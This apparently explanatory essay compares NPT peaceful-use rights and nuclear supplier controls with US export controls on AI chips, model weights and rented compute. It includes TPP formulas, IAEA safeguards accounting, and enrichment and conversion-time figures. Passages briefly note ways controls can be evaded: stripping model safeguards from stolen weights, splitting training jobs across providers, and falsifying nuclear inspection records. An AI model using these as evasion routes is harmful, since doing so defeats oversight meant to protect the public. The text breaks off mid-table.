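# Peaceful-Use Access under Nonproliferation Treaties and Tiered Controls on AI Chips and Model Weights

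## AI chips, model weights and dual-use controls: the basics

Some technologies have large civil value but also a few uses that could cause mass harm. A nuclear reactor supplies electricity, but the industry that fuels it can also make the material for a bomb. When only a few states can make such a technology and most others want it, the makers have to decide whom to supply, on what conditions, and what to do if a buyer breaks those conditions. Governments have argued about these questions for nuclear technology since the 1940s, and the United States has faced a version of them for artificial intelligence since October 2022. It restricts exports of the chips used to train and run large AI models, and it has written, dropped and rewritten controls on the models themselves and on computing power that foreign customers rent.

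The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 wrote into law a bargain under which states that renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections kept a right to civil nuclear technology. AI controls began as restrictions, with no matching promise of access. It is an open question whether anyone could add such a promise, and so restrict the dangerous uses of AI without shutting out most of the states that would accept conditions.

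### Dual use, licences and diversion

Dual-use technology has both civil and dangerous uses. The US legal definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of such technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as terrorist, military or mass-destruction ones. These uses can overlap closely; for example, a centrifuge that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a warhead. The 1960s inspection rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), describe peaceful nuclear technology in their opening paragraph as "closely coupled" with the production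 of weapons material.

How well AI fits this pattern is disputed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the usual comparisons with electricity or the printing press miss the security problem, and that AI belongs with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. They also acknowledge that AI reaches virtually every sector, which makes the comparison harder to act on. A country without an enrichment plant can still buy reactor fuel, but denying a country AI chips to constrain its army also deprives the hospitals, banks and universities that want them.

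An export licence is a government's permission to send a given item to a given recipient abroad. The licence comes from the supplier state, the state whose firms make the technology. For AI chips, the main supplier state is the United States. Factories in Taiwan produce most of the advanced chips, but Washington also claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. After granting a licence, officials worry about diversion, which happens when the buyer passes the item, or its use, to a party or purpose that the licence does not allow. Nuclear exporters began prohibiting diversion in their terms of sale early. The Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters, requires that material from its members' sales to states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "shall not be diverted" to nuclear weapons (United Nations, 2000).

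### Four things to control

A government can control access to AI chips, model weights, rented computing, or a running model. The recipient ends up with something very different in each case.

AI chips are the most tangible of the controlled items. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the very large matrix multiplications that AI models perform, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard case for controlling computing power: large training runs need facilities that use enough electricity to be detectable, suppliers can withhold the chips, and computing power can be quantified. Customs officers can count chips at a border much as inspectors count fuel rods. Unlike a reactor, however, the chips then need no refuelling from the supplier. They can run any program for years, and a smuggler can move them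 in a crate. Ansari points out that export controls depend on verifying end use after the sale and detecting diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. The H100 has counters that log its operations, but engineers added them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed metering designs against an owner who wants to cheat.

Training an AI model produces its weights, which BIS defines as "numerical parameters within an AI model that help determine the model's outputs" (quoted in Mondaq, 2025). In practice, the weights are a file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Nuclear accounting can detect stolen uranium because it is missing from where it was, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, retrain it, and remove the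 model safeguards, which are the refusals and filters its developer built in. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and no one can undo such a release. For closed-weight models, whose developers keep the file to themselves, Hendrycks and colleagues treat the issue as protecting the weights from theft.

A licence requirement governs only where a law-abiding developer may store and host its own model, and it cannot retrieve a copy that has got out. The United States had such a requirement only briefly. BIS created it in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms, removed it in November 2026.

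A company can use chips without having them shipped by renting time on them in someone else's data centre, which is known as remote access. US export law long did not restrict this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older BIS guidance that a seller of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". As a result, companies headquartered in China appeared free to rent the most advanced chips in other countries, though they could not lawfully buy them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for large rentals, with the stated aim of bringing the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipment (BIS, 2026).

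Renting out AI chips allows closer monitoring than selling them, because the data centre operator already records chip-hours, accelerator types and network traffic for billing. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable today, and reports that software using such signals has distinguished AI training from other jobs with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Those results came from cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work, and a customer can also split a large job among several providers. Unlike a chip exporter, the operator can also end the service on any given day. However, a customer who has finished training a model by then can keep the weights, so the cut-off only prevents the training of later models.

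Providing access to a running model gives away the least, because the developer keeps both the weights and the chips while the user only sends requests and receives answers. The developer can read requests, refuse some of them, offer vetted customers a less restricted version, and close accounts. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with companies that synthesise DNA to order, which can screen orders and refuse those for known pathogens. The user keeps only the output, but some outputs, such as working attack code, are all a malicious user needs.

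Hosted access is also the least reliable way for an honest user to have AI. A ministry that builds its services on a hosted model can keep them running only as long as the developer and the developer's government continue to agree. Chips in the ministry's own building do not carry that risk. Greater independence for the recipient therefore means less power for the supplier to intervene. States that fear a cut-off are therefore likely to ask for hardware, while suppliers that fear misuse are likely to offer accounts.

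### Measuring chips: total processing performance

A rule about chips has to specify which chips it covers. The US measure is total processing performance, or TPP, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip could perform at its theoretical peak. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed printed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work fast on short numbers on the same scale as chips that work more slowly on long ones. In BIS's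 example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

For the H100 in its SXM form, the version for large servers, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips over zeros in the data. BIS does not allow the shortcut, and a footnote on an earlier datasheet, NVIDIA (2024), explains that the speeds halve without it. Half of 1,979 is about 989, so for one H100:

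989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The 8-bit speed gives the same result (1,979 × 8). The 64-bit speed gives a much lower one (67 × 64, or about 4,300), so it doesn't count. The NVL version of the chip is slower, at roughly 13,400. "H100-equivalent" here means the SXM figure of about 15,800.

The main US licensing threshold is 4,800 TPP, and a single H100 has more than three times that. The strictest control also covers data-centre chips with as little as 1,600 TPP if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuitry in square millimetres, so a chip with exactly 1,600 TPP is covered if that area is about 270 square millimetres or less. Without the density test, a buyer could assemble the restricted computing power from a larger number of small, efficient chips.

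BIS also adds up TPP across whole installations. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies above 12 million "aggregate TPP", or about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, gives the equivalent as about 750.

TPP measures speed, whereas the EU's AI Act uses a threshold based on total operations. As Ansari describes it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Chips with a combined 12 million TPP perform 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second at peak, so they would reach 10^25 in about 154 days. Real training runs fall well short of peak; at 40% of it, the job would take a little over a year. WilmerHale calls the 12 million threshold "notably low", and it is low compared with what large AI companies operate. Still, a renter who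 stayed just under it could in principle train a model that European law treats as a systemic risk.

### Sorting by item, recipient and use

The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) frames export licensing for US firms as four questions: what is the item, where is it going, who will receive it, and what will they do with it? Destination and end user both describe the recipient, so access can be sorted by item, recipient or use. Tiers are classes of recipients or items for which a government sets separate conditions.

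Sorting by item is easy, since a datasheet is enough to decide most cases, but it puts a cancer institute and a weapons laboratory under the same rules. Sorting by recipient, whether by country or by the location of a company's headquarters, can separate those two only if they are in different tiers, and it gives buyers in the lower tier a reason to go through intermediaries. Sorting by use most directly addresses what governments fear, but it is the hardest to carry out, because the licensing officer has to decide before the goods are used, and the use can change after they arrive.

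Actual rules combine controls on items, recipients and uses. In November 2026 BIS required a licence to send chips above certain TPP and density levels (item) to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for any purpose, with an exemption for companies that have a US headquarters or parent (recipient). It also added a worldwide control on use, which requires a licence if the exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator whose chips are already installed may need a new authorisation if it starts to serve such customers. But this control on use depends mostly on who the data centre's customers are. Only an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks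 products or posts for online shops and social media, depends on what the chips compute.

### Denial, guarantee, checking and withdrawal

Two regimes can sort states in the same way and still treat a law-abiding state very differently. The difference lies in what each regime denies, what it guarantees, how it checks compliance, and who can withdraw access.

The denial is usually easy to find because the rules are written to spell it out. Guarantees are harder to identify, since a permission can look like one. A licence exception, in BIS's definition, allows an exporter to ship under stated conditions something that would otherwise need a licence. It doesn't oblige anyone to sell, and the government that wrote it can delete it. International inspectors check compliance in the nuclear system, whereas the November 2026 rule relies on exporters to collect and keep records of how a foreign data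 centre vets its customers. On withdrawal, A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the US Commerce Secretary may add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, and foreign governments have no vote.

All four questions are easier to answer where the law has a test for whether a state is keeping the rules, as nuclear law does. The guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting governments, tell members not to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the recipient belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is "in full compliance" with it. A recipient also fails if the IAEA's board is considering a staff report that finds it in breach of its safeguards agreement. These are minimum conditions, and meeting them does not entitle a state to delivery. But a state can read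 the conditions in advance, and an international agency, not the seller, makes the finding of breach.

"Compliant state" has no legal meaning of this kind in AI. Malaysia and Brazil, for example, have no AI treaty to comply with. The countries that US chip rules treat most strictly are those under a US arms embargo, and BIS chose the five countries of November 2026 because it judged the risk of diversion there too high. Neither the embargo nor the BIS judgment is a finding that a government broke a commitment about AI.

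## How peaceful use became a treaty right, 1946–1970

### From secrecy to supply

The United States at first kept its nuclear technology to itself. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave a new Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly over fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The Act also banned exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that enforceable international safeguards existed. The ban applied to Britain too, although British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project and Roosevelt had promised Churchill that the collaboration would continue after the war.

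Britain went ahead alone and tested a bomb in October 1952. Congress later loosened the Act so that allies could get American help. Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, cites a letter in which Secretary of State Dean Rusk described the nations that could benefit as those that had already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons.

The United States had also offered an alternative to national secrecy. In June 1946 it presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, proposing an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security. The Authority would inspect and license all other atomic activities and have a duty to foster beneficial uses. States would not have needed a right to enrich uranium, because none would have had its own enrichment plant. The Soviet Union wanted the existing American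 bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its Security Council veto over punishing violators. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

President Eisenhower reversed the policy on 8 December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. By then three states had the bomb, and he said that others, possibly all others, would eventually have the knowledge. If secrecy could not hold, refusing to share would lose the United States customers and influence without stopping anyone. He proposed that the nuclear powers hand over part of their fissile material to an international agency, which would allocate it to electricity, medicine and agriculture. Material in the agency's store could not go into bombs, and recipients would have a reason to let inspectors in. In 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to permit civil co-operation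 agreements.

The agency became the IAEA, whose Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957. The Statute gives it two tasks that are in tension, both reproduced in its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022): to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Safeguards came with the assistance. Under the Statute, the IAEA could inspect what it had supplied, what the parties to a bilateral deal asked it to inspect, and whatever a state volunteered. A state that built a reactor without help did not have to accept inspections. If a recipient cheated, the IAEA's board could report it to the Security Council, suspend assistance and call for the return of what the IAEA had provided.

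The fuel bank never became a major source of fissile material. Shaker found that bilateral agreements remained the main channel, partly because they could cover a reactor's long-term needs in advance, while the IAEA had trouble acting as an intermediary for enrichment. Most buyers therefore depended on a supplier government, usually the United States.

### The treaty's prohibitions

The lecture notes *International Nuclear Controls* (2021) warn against confusing Atoms for Peace with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Both encouraged transfers and inspections, but Atoms for Peace attached conditions to particular goods, while the NPT attached them to a state's whole civil programme.

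The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, spent most of its time on the treaty from July 1965 to April 1968, according to *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009). The United States and the Soviet Union chaired the committee jointly and wrote the drafts. The General Assembly's instructions called for an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between states with nuclear weapons and states without. The other members had some leverage, since a treaty that nobody else signed would be worthless. The first full draft had eight articles, and the second, of January 1968, had eleven. One delegate noted with satisfaction that most of the changes came from proposals made in the committee (*ENDC/PV.358*, the committee's verbatim record). The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970.

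Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Article II forbids the non-nuclear-weapon states to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire them, or to seek help in making them. A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Neither article stops those five from building more weapons or helping one another do so, and India led the protests against that.

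The word "manufacture" was hard to define. Alva Myrdal of Sweden compared it to a ladder and asked which rung the treaty should block. A ban on the final assembly of a bomb would come very late, but a ban on early laboratory research would be intrusive and impossible to enforce. The American answer, which Shaker reproduces, depended on the purpose of the activity. Building a prototype explosive, or components useful only in one, would count as manufacture, but enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme would not, provided it was under safeguards.

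That answer left a state free to go most of the way toward a weapon. Uranium is enriched to about 3% uranium-235 for reactor fuel and can reach 90% for weapons, but the same technique does both. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, treats the American statements as authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the text together and agreed on how to answer other governments' amendments. The Johnson administration gave the Senate the same interpretation in 1968. Goodman worked on nonproliferation at the State Department for 30 years and generally defends the suppliers' side, which makes his acceptance that the treaty permits safeguarded enrichment somewhat more credible.

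### What Article IV gives, and what its drafters left out

Article IV has two paragraphs, and most of the later argument comes from treating them as one. The first protects a freedom to act, the "inalienable right" of every party to study, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful ends, "without discrimination", as long as it keeps to Articles I and II. In the second, as printed in the UN disarmament office's official text, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". They also have the right to take part in that exchange, and parties "in a position to do so" are to co-operate in contributing to other states' civil programmes.

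The August 1967 draft offered much less, only a right to take part in the exchange of information. An official history by the U.S. State Department lists amendments to that draft from Brazil, Italy, Mexico, Nigeria, Romania and others. Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who sat in the negotiations, followed the ones on peaceful use through to the final text:

| Proposer | What the proposal would have added | Outcome |
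|---|---|---|
| Mexico | A "duty to contribute" to other states' civil programmes | Softened to "co-operate in contributing" |
| Nigeria | An undertaking to facilitate exchange, in place of a bare right to take part | The final text has both |
| Italy | A separate paragraph on the supply of fissile material and equipment | Only the words "equipment" and "materials" went in |
| Romania | The words "on a basis of equality" in the paragraph on the right to use nuclear energy | Romania did not pursue it; Canada had called it redundant |
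| Brazil | A right to make nuclear explosives for civil use | Never entered the text |
| Nigeria | Annual reports to the IAEA on all nuclear co-operation | The United States objected to the burden, and Nigeria dropped it |
| Chile | Attention to the less developed countries | The final text has "due consideration" for their needs |

Mexico's proposal came closest to creating a duty to supply. Under its wording, quoted in the U.S. Mission's cable from Geneva, *The Mexican Amendments*, parties in a position to do so "have the duty to contribute, according to their ability". Canada objected that other states might read "duty" as an obligation to meet every request. The British delegate feared that some countries would expect "to receive for nothing what other countries have worked hard to produce". Even Mexico called the proposed obligation "imperfect and general", since it would ultimately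 depend on the will of the nuclear powers. Shaker considers the final wording, "co-operate in contributing", weaker than a plain promise to contribute.

Italy wanted nuclear fuel because it had little coal or oil and had bought American-designed reactors that ran on enriched uranium, which only the five nuclear-weapon states then produced. In August 1967 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers regularly transfer agreed amounts of fissile material to non-nuclear states at a reduced price. Delegates praised the idea but never seriously examined it. Italy then tried for the separate paragraph on supply but got only two words in the article. It also got an assurance outside the article, in the General Assembly resolution that commended the treaty, which says that signatories "will be able to acquire" fissile material and equipment. This is the plainest assurance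 of supply in the record, but the resolution does not bind suppliers.

Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, testified to the Senate that Article IV would require parties to co-operate only as far as they were in a position to, and that reciprocity might be a factor. His commission added that the article did not oblige the United States to meet every request, did not override the Atomic Energy Act, and left Washington to decide on co-operation case by case.

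Governments that wanted the text to promise more read it in much the same way at the time. India told the General Assembly that the obligation to co-operate was not a binding commitment, South Africa called it hardly adequate, and Ghana complained that it left non-nuclear states in a position of inferiority. These complaints are good evidence for the narrow reading, because the states that made them would have gained from the broad one.

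Joining the NPT did not clearly bring better access than staying out. When a senator asked Secretary of State William Rogers whether the treaty distinguished between signatories and others in nuclear co-operation, he said he did not think so. At a conference of non-nuclear states in 1968, Pakistan proposed withholding nuclear assistance from countries that had neither signed the NPT nor accepted equivalent commitments. India, the apparent target, and several other countries objected, and the final resolution called only for access for students and scientists.

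### The reading held by Iran and many developing states

Many developing countries argue from sovereignty that every state's right to nuclear energy existed before the treaty, so "inalienable" means that no group of suppliers can narrow it afterwards. In 1968, a Romanian delegate called the right an essential attribute of national independence. These countries also argue that the treaty distinguishes peaceful from explosive uses but has no category of "sensitive" technology, so exporters' lists of sensitive items impose a restriction to which the other parties never agreed. In their view, once a state has renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, the "fullest possible exchange" should include enrichment and reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel).

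They can also quote the US delegate who introduced the final wording of Article IV in May 1968 and described it as "a commitment to action by nuclear Powers" and by all others able to contribute. An undertaking to facilitate must require something, and it is hard to say that a government is facilitating when it refuses to sell a safeguarded plant to a state in good standing.

After the main exporters agreed on common restrictions in the 1970s, the complaint sharpened. In 1979 the summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, the bloc of states outside the two Cold War alliances, expressed concern at "the monopolistic policies of nuclear supplier countries" and affirmed each country's right to set its nuclear programme according to its own priorities. Shaker largely agreed. He thought the exporters' aim of preventing proliferation was legitimate, but that guidelines drawn up in secret, without the developing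 countries, violated the essence of the co-operation that Article IV prescribes.

According to Goodman, Iran argues that international sanctions on its nuclear programme and the attacks on its nuclear facilities violate its rights under the NPT. Some states also hold that others have a duty to respect their decisions about the fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium ore to used fuel. The US replies, in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, that any right to benefits depends on complying with the treaty's prohibitions, and that suppliers have a responsibility too, because Article I bars them from assisting a weapons programme.

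The negotiating record contains no promise of any named technology and no duty on a particular supplier to deliver one. Governments proposed stronger supply commitments, but the drafters omitted or weakened them. The record also does not support the claim that the treaty bans enrichment in non-nuclear states, because the United States told those states that it didn't. A state in compliance may build an enrichment plant, but no other state has to help. This right is substantial for a country with its own engineers and money. Most of the treaty's members in 1970 had neither, so the right's practical value to them depended largely on what suppliers chose to sell.

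What the record leaves open is who judges compliance and what follows from a breach. Those questions depend on Article III.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Under Article III each non-nuclear-weapon state accepts IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Exporters may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any such state, party or not, unless safeguards cover the material concerned. The nuclear-weapon states accepted no such duty, but they have since volunteered to accept some safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that for 2024 the IAEA could conclude only that material in "selected facilities" in those five countries had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, still have older-style safeguards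 agreements that cover only specified items.

A state first declares each nuclear facility by filling in a design questionnaire that covers the layout, the form and quantity of the nuclear material, how the material moves through the plant and how the operator will account for it. Under the IAEA's current rules, the state must provide preliminary information as soon as it decides to build. Full safeguards procedures start after mining and ore processing, when uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel.

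Accounting follows. The IAEA divides a plant into material balance areas and picks points at which to measure what enters and leaves. The sum is the same as in a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If the closing measurement gives 507 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. A gap alone does not prove theft, because it may equally come from residue in the pipes or measurement error. The problem grows with the size of the plant.

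Inspectors then check the accounts against the material. They compare records with reports, count and measure items, take samples for laboratory analysis, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The IAEA's list of ways to defeat these checks includes falsifying records, replacing fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection. An operator can also hide small thefts within normal measurement error.

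How much missing material matters? The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount with which it cannot exclude the making of a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in processing, so it is not the same as a critical mass. The IAEA also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb components:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
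|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Reactor fuel enriched to 3% contains 75 kg of uranium-235 in every 2.5 tonnes, while about 28 kg of metal enriched to 90% contains 25 kg. For a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

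The conversion times apply to a state that has already built the necessary workshops, practised with substitute materials and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They exclude transport and final assembly. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection time, the period within which the IAEA aims to notice a diversion, should roughly match the conversion times. In practice the IAEA's standard goals have been one month for unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. A state with metal in store and everything else ready could finish the components in 7 to 10 days, before an inspection that arrived exactly on schedule.

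The IAEA's inspection goal has two parts. For each accounting period, the agency wants to be able to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity, including by taking a little at a time. It also makes interim checks to rule out the sudden removal of that amount. Safeguards deter both kinds of removal through the risk of early detection, but cannot physically prevent them. The IAEA concedes that this deterrent effect is essentially impossible to quantify.

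The system's largest weakness was that it relied on what states declared. In the early 1990s, inspectors learned of undeclared material and sites in states with full safeguards agreements. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and wider access in states that accept it. The agency can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities, only for states that have accepted the protocol.

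According to Goodman, activities under safeguards are presumed peaceful, but a state loses that presumption if it works in secret or diverts material. The IAEA confirmed in 2003 that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities, and in 2005 its board found Iran in non-compliance. The Security Council later imposed sanctions that restricted nuclear co-operation with Iran, as it did with Iraq and North Korea. Its authority to do so came from the UN Charter and did not depend on Article IV. An international body can therefore cut off a state's access after a finding of breach, but a supplier can refuse a state even if it has committed no breach.

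### Article V: the promise that lapsed

The treaty's most specific promise of supply concerned peaceful nuclear explosions. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours and to release gas from rock. Articles I and II cover "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, so non-nuclear states had to give up this technology, and they asked for something in return. Brazil wanted to keep the right to make such devices itself. Mexico proposed instead that the nuclear-weapon states provide the service through international bodies, and Article V follows that approach. It promises non-nuclear parties the potential benefits of peaceful explosions without discrimination, under international observation, and at a price that is as low as possible and excludes research and development costs. Article IV sets no such terms for reactors or fuel.

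Nobody ever provided the service of peaceful nuclear explosions. Fallout and poor economics counted against it, but the bigger problem was that a charge able to excavate a harbour could also destroy one. An inspector can check whether a power station's uranium is still enriched to 3%, but only the owner's stated intention separates a civil nuclear explosive from a military one. On 18 May 1974 India, which had refused to join the NPT, tested a device that it called peaceful, and other governments concluded that India could now make a bomb.

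The United States ended its civil nuclear explosion programme in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union carried out its last civil explosion in 1988. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, prohibits nuclear explosions for any purpose. In 2000 the NPT's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of that ban but left the article's text unchanged.

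## Nuclear supplier controls and fuel guarantees, 1974–2026

### India's test and the first supplier rules

In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied under a 1956 agreement. The United States had sold India heavy water for the reactor. India had promised both governments that it would use their supplies for peaceful purposes, but neither deal provided for inspections. India separated the plutonium in its own plant.

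India maintained that it had kept its promise of peaceful use because the explosion was peaceful. This claim had some basis in 1974, since the NPT itself promised its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. Canada had warned India in 1971 that an explosion would put their nuclear co-operation at risk. Canada suspended the co-operation within days of the test and ended it in 1976, but by then India had the plutonium and knew how to make more. Suppliers concluded that a promise of peaceful use had to explicitly rule out every kind of nuclear explosion and be verifiable.

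Exporting governments began meeting as the Zangger Committee in 1971 to agree on which equipment Article III of the NPT covered. In 1974 they published their first list, known as a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. It includes reactors, heavy water, and equipment for enrichment and reprocessing.

France sold reactors and reprocessing plants but did not join the NPT until 1992, so rules based on the treaty did not bind it. In 1975 seven supplier governments, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London, and the group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Goodman dates its first guidelines to 1977. The guidelines adopted the trigger list and added conditions. The buyer's government had to protect the material against theft, impose the same conditions on anyone it resold the goods to, and promise not to make any nuclear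 explosive device. If the buyer copied an imported enrichment or reprocessing plant, inspectors had to have access to the copy too. Members also agreed to show restraint in selling such plants, even under safeguards.

This restraint affected South Korea early. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975, and the reprocessing plant it wanted from France would have been under safeguards. The deal collapsed in early 1976 under American pressure. Washington had good reason to object because it knew South Korea was also exploring a bomb, but no international body had found South Korea in breach of any obligation.

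Until 1992, a country outside the NPT could buy a reactor by accepting inspections at that reactor alone, while making bomb material at an uninspected site. That year the NSG made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, so a non-nuclear-weapon state now has to accept inspections of all its nuclear material before members will sell it anything on the trigger list. The rule exempted existing contracts, and members may still ship what an existing plant needs for safety. Russia relied on the safety exception to send fuel to India in 2001, although most other members objected.

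The NSG also adopted a second list in 1992, for dual-use goods such as machine tools, carbon fibre, special steels and vacuum pumps. Iraq had bought many such goods for a secret weapons programme, and the trigger list did not cover them. A car-parts factory that buys a machine tool has no nuclear material to inspect, so the exporting government instead considers the end user and the stated purpose. It should refuse if the goods would go to a weapons programme or to nuclear work outside safeguards, or if it thinks the risk of diversion is too high.

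The United States had required full-scope safeguards under its own law since 1978, and this requirement again affected India. In 1963 Washington had agreed to supply fuel for the Tarapur power station for 30 years. India kept the station under safeguards, as agreed, but refused to open the rest of its programme to them, so the United States stopped supplying the fuel. France took over in the early 1980s. Congress had changed the conditions fifteen years into the contract even though India had not misused the Tarapur fuel, and countries that distrust fuel guarantees have cited the case ever since.

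### Inspecting what a state has not declared

Iraq had full-scope safeguards throughout the 1980s. IAEA inspectors visited the declared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, and found the accounts in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment elsewhere on the same site. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In North Korea, laboratory analysis in 1992 indicated that the operators had separated plutonium more often than they had declared. The inspectors could not establish how much plutonium, because the government refused them access to two suspected waste sites.

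The IAEA responded to these failures with the Additional Protocol of 1997. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that favours tighter controls, explains that inspections under an ordinary safeguards agreement apply only where there is nuclear material. A workshop that builds centrifuges contains none, and uranium ore doesn't count as nuclear material.

A state that accepts the protocol declares its centrifuge workshops, uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and relevant imports. The IAEA can compare these declarations with one another and with what exporters report. It can ask at short notice to see any building on a nuclear site, and can visit undeclared locations to resolve an inconsistency. Inspectors can take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of enrichment that the operator has tried to clean up.

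The protocol is voluntary. By the Arms Control Association's count, 144 states and Euratom, the European nuclear community, have ratified one. Brazil and Argentina have not, though they inspect each other through a joint agency. Brazil objects partly on grounds of fairness. It has already renounced nuclear weapons and accepted full-scope safeguards, and it sees little reason to accept more intrusion while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals.

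### From fuel technology to fuel supply

Civil nuclear technology continued to spread under these controls. Goodman reports that the number of countries with nuclear power grew from six in 1968 to more than 30 now, and that the IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million to $156 million in 2024. Assistance grew about 50% more than prices, population and the agency's larger membership can explain. He argues from this record that there is little evidence for the complaint that export controls infringe developing countries' rights. The figures show that most compliant states were not shut out of nuclear medicine, agriculture or electricity. They are weaker evidence about enrichment and reprocessing, because they leave out what suppliers refused to provide.

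Suppliers worry about enrichment in particular because civil fuel takes most of the work needed for a bomb. Engineers measure that work in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material. Making 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium, with waste at 0.3%, takes about 193 SWU. A plant that starts with partly enriched uranium needs far less:

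| Starting material | SWU still needed for 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 193 | 0% |
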